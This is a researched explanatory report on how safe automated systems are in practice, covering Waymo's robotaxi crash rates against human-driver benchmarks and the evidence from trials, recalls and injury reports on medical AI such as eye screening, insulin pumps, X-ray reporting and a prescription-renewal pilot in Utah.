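Robotaxis share city streets with other traffic. The best evidence on the safety of driverless cars on open roads comes from Waymo, which publishes both its crashes and its driverless mileage.

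Waymo counts its crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. Those reports list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), but they include many trivial contacts. In 41 per cent of the company's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. People seldom call the police about such contact. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. It counts these crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside its cars.

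The human benchmark starts with police reports and mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi's rate with the number of crashes would make it look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers.

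The company then makes two adjustments, one of which is for location. Suppose drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If people do a quarter of their driving downtown, their average is three. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, its crash rate should be compared with a human rate of five.

The other adjustment is for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 per cent of all injury crashes. Dividing the police-reported figure by 0.68 raises the human benchmark by almost half. Without this adjustment, Waymo's total would still be about 74 per cent lower than the human one, instead of 82 per cent.

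In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark. The reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections. By March 2026 the fleet had driven over 220 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes. The latest figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles. The first three pairs of counts below are derived from Waymo's percentages.

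| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 per cent |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 per cent |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 per cent |
| An injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 per cent |
| An injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86 per cent |

Three serious crashes are few, so chance could have affected the result. Waymo calculates the uncertainty with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with the 58 crashes expected, that means a true reduction of 85 to 99 per cent. The calculation assumes the benchmark of 58 is exact. It also relies on police reports for the severity of each injury, and Waymo marks the severity as "unknown" if it can't obtain the report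 in time. If three of these crashes turned out to be serious, the estimated reduction would be 90 per cent.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its mileage is now almost exactly the 275 million miles that RAND calculated would be needed to show that driverless cars match the human death rate, but that figure assumed no deaths, and Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

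Human drivers on similar urban roads would be in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If two of Waymo's three most serious crashes were fatal, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 6 per cent chance of having two or fewer. This suggests that Waymo's vehicles are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for injuries.

### An outside check

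Waymo's staff wrote much of the research behind its figures, so an independent count is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide one in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. They used a different method, reading the narrative of every reported crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They ignored damage to the expensive sensors, because a light bump can break them.

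Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo vehicles had 64 crashes that met or might have met this test, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower, with an uncertainty range of 60 to 75 per cent.

The result depends on that judgement. All 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes in the sample would give a rate of 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83 per cent above the human rate. Only the 25 that the researchers confidently considered reportable would give 0.5, or 88 per cent below it. The first comparison is unfair because the human figure leaves out minor contacts. Teoh and colleagues chose the more cautious of the other two.

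Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, though the Austin rate was based on two crashes.

San Francisco also shows how much the benchmark matters. Waymo's adjusted figure for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27, because they used the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes. They found that Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco was 76 per cent lower than the human rate, while Waymo reports 90 per cent. Waymo's benchmark probably better reflects the streets its cars use, but it relies on more modelling.

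Some of the apparent improvement comes from cars travelling empty. A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure, and 31 of the 64 cars in the IIHS count were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all American operators, compared how often crashes above a minimum severity caused an injury. The share was 66 per cent for human drivers, 28 per cent for all driverless cars, and 44 per cent for driverless cars with someone inside. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars.

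Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence against the claim that injury crashes fell only because the cars had empty seats.

There is little sign that Waymo's cars cause more rear-end crashes by braking abruptly, which is another suspicion about cautious robotaxis. Although the driverless car was about eight times as likely to be the one in front in rear-end crashes above Jang's minimum severity, Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 per cent less often per mile than they hit cars with human drivers. The margin of error just includes no difference, so Waymo's braking may not prevent these crashes.

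### Which drivers, which roads, which software?

All these studies compare robotaxis with the average driver, not with the "careful and competent" driver that British law uses as its standard. Nobody knows how many miles careful drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated. If they had serious crashes at half the average rate, the expected number would fall from 58 to 29, and Waymo's three would still be 90 per cent lower.

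Critics cited by Infobae argue that comparing new cars with a fleet full of old ones mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Research by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering about 25 million miles, found that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the general population of cars and 90 per cent fewer than recent models. So newer equipment explains little of the difference in claims.

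The figures apply only to the places and conditions the fleet has driven in. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. The cities have little snow, and the benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day. The published totals also exclude freeways, so they don't cover the closed freeway lanes that led to Waymo's recalls.

Waymo's dashboard combines the miles driven by every software version, so a reader could miss a release that was less safe. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes and ran for five million miles before anyone corrected it, it would add about three crashes to the total of 183, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82.1 to 81.8 per cent.

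The safety record also reflects the work of remote staff, not just the cars' own performance. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across part of San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road. The company said the cars had sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Remote support may therefore work badly when many cars in an area need help at the same time, even if it works well for a few.

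Crash data miss some kinds of harm. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars interfering with its crews. If a patient died because a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, crash data would not include the death. Waymo's count also omits crashes in which another vehicle swerves around a Waymo without touching it and hits something else. Police databases leave out untouched vehicles too, so the two counts are consistent, but the comparison favours whichever kind of driver causes more of these crashes. According to Infobae, Koopman has argued that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations that play down unusual cases.

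### A child and a flooded road

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle, and the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before hitting the child. The company's model predicted that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, with more than five times as much kinetic energy.

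This comparison starts when the child appears, and assumes that the human driver was going just as fast. A careful driver outside a school at drop-off time may already have slowed down. With constant braking from the same point, a car that slows from 17 mph to 6 would have stopped if its initial speed had been no more than

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

Driving just over 1 mph slower might therefore have prevented the collision. The Waymo car may have approached with too little care and still braked better than a person would have. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board both opened investigations.

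In May 2026 Waymo issued a recall because its cars could drive onto flooded roads. A weakness like this can be severe and still hardly change the average crash rate. Suppose one mile in 10,000 is flooded and the cars have one serious crash every 10,000 flooded miles. That rate would be almost 500 times the human average for all roads. Over the fleet's 271.3 million miles it would add about three serious crashes, and the overall reduction in serious crashes would still be 90 per cent.

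The average could also hide a higher injury rate near schools. If three of the 93 pedestrians whom human drivers would have injured were near schools, Waymo's cars could have injured six there and one elsewhere, and still been 93 per cent better overall. Nothing suggests that this happened. But Waymo's cars did pass stopped school buses, and that needed correcting even if they were safer than human drivers everywhere else.

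### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Other American companies must report crashes, but they don't have to publish how far they drive. Without mileage, nobody can calculate their crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues found ten crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, that people might have reported to the police. That would be a good record if Zoox's cars had driven 50 million miles, but a terrible one if they had driven only 500,000.

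Tesla publishes crash rates for its driver-assistance software, but a person must watch the road and intervene when necessary, so the rates don't show how often the software would crash on its own. In China, Baidu and its competitors publish figures on rides or distance, but the country has no public record of individual crashes, as the US does, that outsiders could use to check safety claims.

Waymo's safety results can't be assumed to apply to other operators. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco and found that Cruise crashed more often per mile than Waymo, though this was based on less than a million miles. Jang included every American operator by comparing types of crash instead of crash rates, but 79 per cent of the driverless crashes involved Waymo vehicles.

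Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage by month and location, separating driverless from supervised miles. IIHS's president, David Harkey, considers the current system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

### What regulators require before removing the driver

A company can't use driverless crash statistics to justify its first driverless trip. Waymo says its public figures aren't meant to establish whether a car is safe enough. It decides that before each release, using a safety case. It has publicly described the structure of the safety case but hasn't released all the evidence.

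Two standards guide safety arguments for driverless vehicles. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera can't distinguish deep water from wet asphalt. Engineers look for conditions that expose such limits, reduce the risk from the known ones, and gather evidence that few unknown ones remain. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case should address, from sensors to maintenance and remote staff, and calls for independent assessment. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a driving test.

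The UN rules adopted in June 2026 require a safety case for approval. Manufacturers will also have to put the vehicle through tests, report on its performance in use and show that they have a system for managing safety. The rules are not yet in force and won't automatically change American law.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards for features such as brakes and crash protection. None of those standards tests whether software can drive. States decide whether a driverless car may operate, and their requirements vary widely. In California, one agency issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public use, and another licenses passenger services. The state's power to withdraw permission has mattered more than any federal approval, as it did with Cruise and with Waymo's freeway driving.

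Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require government authorisation before a vehicle can legally drive itself. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator must oversee journeys when nobody on board is in charge. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with trials of passenger services under separate permits before then.

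The European Union already approves small series of fully automated vehicles. Its 2022 regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for putting them on the market. At 25 mph, the American death rate is about 2.7 per ten million hours, so the criterion is stricter than that rate but much looser than aviation's. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer that relied only on driving to show it had met the criterion would need 30 million hours without a death. At the same speed, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times Waymo's published total.

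## How safe has automated decision-making in healthcare been?

Researchers can calculate Waymo's injury rate because the company publishes its mileage and must report its crashes. Makers of medical AI rarely publish how many patients their products have assessed, and a patient whose illness a product missed may not find out for years. Most evidence on the safety of these products therefore comes from trials. The more a doctor checks a product's answers during a trial, the less researchers can learn about how safe the product would be on its own, because the doctor can correct its mistakes before they affect the patient's care.

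### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause loss of sight, but early treatment usually prevents blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and neural networks check the images for signs such as tiny haemorrhages. The system then refers the patient to an eye specialist, recommends another test in a year, or reports that the photographs aren't good enough.

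Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the trial behind this decision. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary-care sites, where ordinary staff took the photographs after four hours of training. The developers had frozen the software beforehand. Expert photographers also took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and a specialist centre graded them to establish the right answer. Both results were available for 819 patients:

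| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| System refers the patient | 173 | 65 |
| System does not | 25 | 556 |

The researchers reported a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients found) of 87.2 per cent and a specificity (the share of other patients correctly cleared) of 90.7 per cent. Both figures were statistically adjusted, so they differ slightly from the raw counts. The targets, which the team had discussed with the FDA, were 85 and 82.5 per cent. About one negative result in 23 was wrong, but the system missed only one of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

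Working alone, the system missed 13 per cent of cases. Ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly did worse in earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, finding only 33 to 73 per cent of cases by the same standard. However, 40 patients had no grade from the specialist centre, and if the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system.

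The system checks only for diabetic eye disease. Six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, got a negative result. A patient who takes that result to mean their eyes are healthy could be worse off than one who was never screened and still plans to see an optician.

Later tests have been much larger. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a study in which EyeArt, a rival system, found 95.7 per cent of the cases that needed referral in 30,405 English screening episodes. Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, ran EyeArt on images from 101,710 past visits to 404 clinics. Both studies measured agreement with human graders, and the second came largely from the developer.

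The maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for its diagnoses and says that more than 1,000 clinics have used it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Nobody seems to have published how many patients in those clinics lost sight after a negative result. The clearest benefit so far is that more people get tested. In a trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues of young people with diabetes, everyone offered the automated test during a clinic visit completed it, while 22 per cent of those told to see an eye doctor did so.

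Testing more patients matters more than a few points of accuracy. Suppose 1,000 patients have retinopathy that needs a specialist. If half of them see an eye doctor who catches 73 per cent of cases, 365 are diagnosed. If a machine tests all 1,000 and catches 87 per cent, it finds 870. Even if a third of those never go to the specialist, 580 do.

### Insulin pumps that set their own dose

An automated insulin delivery system makes far more decisions than an eye test and carries them out itself. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, and software uses the readings to adjust how much insulin a pump delivers. Most of these systems still need the patient to enter meals, because insulin injected after glucose has started to rise works too slowly to offset a large meal.

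One widely used program, Control-IQ, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and then applies written rules. These are its standard settings:

| Predicted glucose (mmol/L) | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 3.9 | Stop the background insulin |
| 3.9 to 6.25 | Reduce it |
| 6.25 to 8.9 | Keep the patient's usual rate |
| Above 8.9 | Increase it |
| Above 10 | Also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

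Insulin can't be removed from the body once it has been given, so the program doses cautiously. It accounts for insulin that is still working and gives only 60 per cent of the correction dose it calculates. If the full correction is three units, it gives 1.8 and waits at least an hour before giving another correction. A wrong prediction then does less harm, and the next readings can show the error.

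Sue Brown and colleagues tested Control-IQ in a 2019 trial with 168 people who had type 1 diabetes. Among the 112 who used it, the share of time their glucose was between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L rose from 61 to 71 per cent over six months. The other 56 used a sensor and an ordinary pump, and stayed at 59 per cent. The difference was about 2.6 hours a day.

Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. But 112 people over six months amount to only 56 years of use, so by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as about five episodes per 100 patients a year. One user of the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the tube that delivers the insulin failed.

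The largest recalls have also involved parts outside the control software. Medtronic recalled 322,005 pumps, including its first automated model, because the ring that holds the insulin cartridge in place could break. By February 2020 the FDA knew of 2,175 injuries and one death linked to these pumps. In 2024 Tandem, which makes Control-IQ, recalled a phone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery. The company had received 224 reports of injury.

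In November 2025 Abbott warned that about three million glucose sensors might give falsely low readings. It had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths that might be connected. An automated insulin pump that acts on such a reading withholds insulin from a patient who needs it, much as the 737 MAX's software pushed the plane's nose down in response to a false angle-of-attack reading. Many people use these sensors without an automated pump, though, so the figures can't show how often pumps withheld insulin because of a false reading.

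### Can a machine report a normal chest X-ray?

Radiologists spend much of their time on chest X-rays that show nothing wrong. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) mentions an estimated 330,000 X-rays in Britain that had waited more than 30 days for a report. Software could report the normal X-rays and leave the rest to people. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, already has European approval for this use, but British law forbids it by requiring a human operator to sign the report.

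In 2023 Louis Plesner and colleagues compared Oxipit's software with the radiologists' original reports for 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The software classified 99.1 per cent of the abnormal X-rays as abnormal, and the radiologists 72.3 per cent. For X-rays with critical findings, the figures were 99.8 and 93.5 per cent.

The comparison makes the software look better than it is, because its makers had set it to call an X-ray abnormal on the slightest doubt, and it cleared only 28 per cent of the normal ones. A radiologist who flagged X-rays as readily would also miss very little. In a 2024 study of another program, Plesner's team found that at cautious settings the program made no more critical misses than radiologists did, but its mistakes were on average more serious. One likely reason is that radiologists know why the patient came in.

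Estimates of how often radiologists miss findings vary widely. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software checked 25,104 X-rays that had already been reported, and researchers confirmed relevant missed findings in 35 of them, or 0.1 per cent. That is a minimum, because the researchers could confirm only what the software had flagged. *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)* cites evidence that readers miss 19 per cent of early lung cancers that appear as nodules. The first figure is a share of all X-rays and the second is a share of the cancers present, so a machine could look worse than people on one measure and better on the other.

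The same software can also be much safer in one place than in another. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* found that software could clear about half of normal X-rays at hospitals where 29 per cent were normal, which would save 15 per cent of the reporting work. If such software missed 1 per cent of abnormal X-rays, then among 100,000 patients at these hospitals it would wrongly clear 710 and rightly clear 14,500, so about one "normal" report in 21 would be wrong. In a screening programme where 5 per cent of X-rays are abnormal, the same software would wrongly clear 50 and rightly clear 47,500, so about one "normal" report in 950 would be wrong.

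Radiologists can't catch the machine's mistakes on X-rays they no longer read. Nash and colleagues suggest having them read a random sample of the X-rays it has cleared. By the 3/n rule, a hospital would have to recheck about 3,000 and find no errors to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 were cleared by mistake.

### Mammography with a radiologist still reading

The strongest trial of AI in cancer screening, MASAI, tested software that worked with radiologists. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University.

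Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. The key measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one that screening either missed or could not yet detect.

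| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5 per cent | 73.8 per cent |
| Specificity | 98.5 per cent | 98.5 per cent |

Radiologists also did 44 per cent less screen reading, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. ecancer reports that AI support reduced later diagnoses by 12 per cent, but the trial can't prove that it did. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about 13 between counts of that size. The trial did show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, which is what it was designed to test.

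MASAI doesn't establish that the software could screen women by itself, because a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. If the software gave a cancer a low score and the radiologist spotted it anyway, that counted as a success. A test of the software alone would need a group whose low-risk scans nobody read, or at least a count of the cancers that radiologists found in scans the software had scored as low-risk. The workload result makes such a trial attractive, but MASAI was safe to run because radiologists still read the scans. AJMC quotes the lead author, Jessie Gommers, as saying that the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

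### Prescriptions in Utah

Clinicians have also begun to use language models, the technology behind chatbots, when treating patients. In a 2025 study of 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, Robert Korom and colleagues tested a model that checked clinicians' decisions and gave advice they could ignore. Clinicians who had the model made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it, but the study didn't show that patients recovered better.

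Utah is trying to go further with a pilot, announced in January 2026, in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to a contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The software may renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, controlled drugs and changes of treatment.

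In the first phase of Doctronic's AI prescription renewal program in Utah, a clinician has to authorise every renewal. The company will check 10 per cent of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The first reports described the program as working "without physician involvement", in the words of Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

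The state has published results for the first five months. Scaled to 1,000 requests, they look roughly like this:

| Per 1,000 requests | Number |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 720 |
| … and the first doctor wanted more information | 65 |
| … and the second doctor did not approve either | 22 |
| Software passed the request to a doctor | 280 |
| … and the doctor thought this overcautious | 87 |

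Doctors therefore agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals at first and 97 per cent after a second review. The second review could only raise the figure, because it covered only renewals that the first doctor had questioned. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 that the first doctors accepted, they would probably have objected to some. The reviewers work for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

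The doctors also judged each case on the information the software had collected. If the software failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might not know to ask about it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record, which might expose some of these gaps.

After about three months, the state knew of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements it analysed as minor-to-moderate risk at most. This is encouraging, but a doctor was checking every renewal, so it mostly shows that the software and a doctor together are safe. The company's claim in Fortune (2026) that the system matches clinicians 99.2 per cent of the time is no better evidence, because it comes from the company's own review of 500 urgent-care cases, a different task from renewals.

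The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after it was made, called in April for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, but this will no longer be true in the second phase. Reviewers would need to see about 30,000 renewals without serious harm to rule out a rate above one in 10,000. If they check one renewal in ten, the software will have issued about 300,000 by then.

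Utah has started other pilots without waiting for those numbers. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists three more companies: Legion, Nolla and August AI. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that these pilots extend to first prescriptions for acne, where the software has no earlier doctor's decision to rely on.

### What recalls and injury reports can show

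In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall records. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, counting a recall once for each device it covered. Of these, 109 concerned wrong diagnoses or measurements, and 79 came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical testing were more likely to be recalled.

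*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link between testing and recalls. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices studied, including 7.8 per cent of those with no clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical device with no reported safety problems was 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely.

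A low recall rate is weak evidence of safety, because a device is recalled only after someone notices a problem. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found only 943 such reports for AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Most were about two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter.

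The eye-screening trial shows how much these reports leave out. In a few months, IDx-DR missed disease in 25 of 819 patients while meeting its specification. In ordinary use, nobody would have compared its answers with a specialist's, and a missed case does not necessarily count as a malfunction.

The reports that do exist are hard to interpret. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 73 per cent didn't record whether a health professional had made the report. Two described deaths, but in both cases the family member who called didn't blame the device. One false negative on a heart scan was a human analyst's mistake. No one can calculate a rate of events from the reports, because the database doesn't record how often people use each device.

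Some errors can be found only by comparing many predictions with what happened to the patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80 per cent chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. No single patient's outcome would prove the prediction wrong, since a patient with an 80 per cent chance of disease may still be healthy.

### Why slow harm is hard to see

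Errors by automated medical systems can be harder to notice than car collisions, which leave a time, a place and a recording. If a system misses retinopathy, the patient may lose sight years later, after changing doctors, and the disease will look like the cause. The Boston thyroid alert failed for more than three years before anyone noticed.

Hospitals can't easily find such harm by counting deaths either. Suppose 5,000 patients a year go through a system that raises their risk of dying from 2 to 2.2 per cent. The hospital should expect 110 deaths instead of 100, but the number normally varies by about 10 from year to year, so the increase would look like an ordinary bad year. A hundred such hospitals would together expect 11,000 deaths instead of 10,000, with a normal variation of only about 100. The harm would be obvious at that scale, but only to someone who had pooled the records and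 compared them with those of similar patients treated without the system.

Harm from an automated medical decision can go unnoticed, whereas a crash that did as much harm would be obvious. This is a reason to want better evidence before releasing a medical system than the lack of visible accidents might suggest is needed. Doctors also make mistakes whose effects appear slowly and are just as hard to count, so a machine's unnoticed errors don't by themselves show that it is worse than the care it replaces.

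### What regulators ask for

The FDA has three main routes to market. Most AI devices use 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Lee and colleagues point out that this doesn't require prospective testing on people. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, as IDx-DR did, which requires its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. Some software that only advises clinicians needs no authorisation, which is how the Epic sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals.

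By December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of them to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as survival, serious complications or daily functioning. The search relied partly on trial numbers in FDA summaries, so it probably missed some trials.

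Not every device needs a trial that measures patient outcomes. Doctors already know that treating retinopathy early saves sight, so a screening test that finds it accurately will help if patients then get treatment. Outcome trials are much more important for sepsis alarms and prescribing programs, because their effect depends on what clinicians and patients do next. Good evidence for the first version of a device matters more when a predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer update it without a new application.

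In the European Union, an AI device needs a CE mark under medical-device law, and for most diagnostic software an independent body has to check the evidence. The EU's AI Act will treat devices that need this check as high-risk and add duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, manufacturers have to meet only the medical-device rules and the parts of the Act that already apply.
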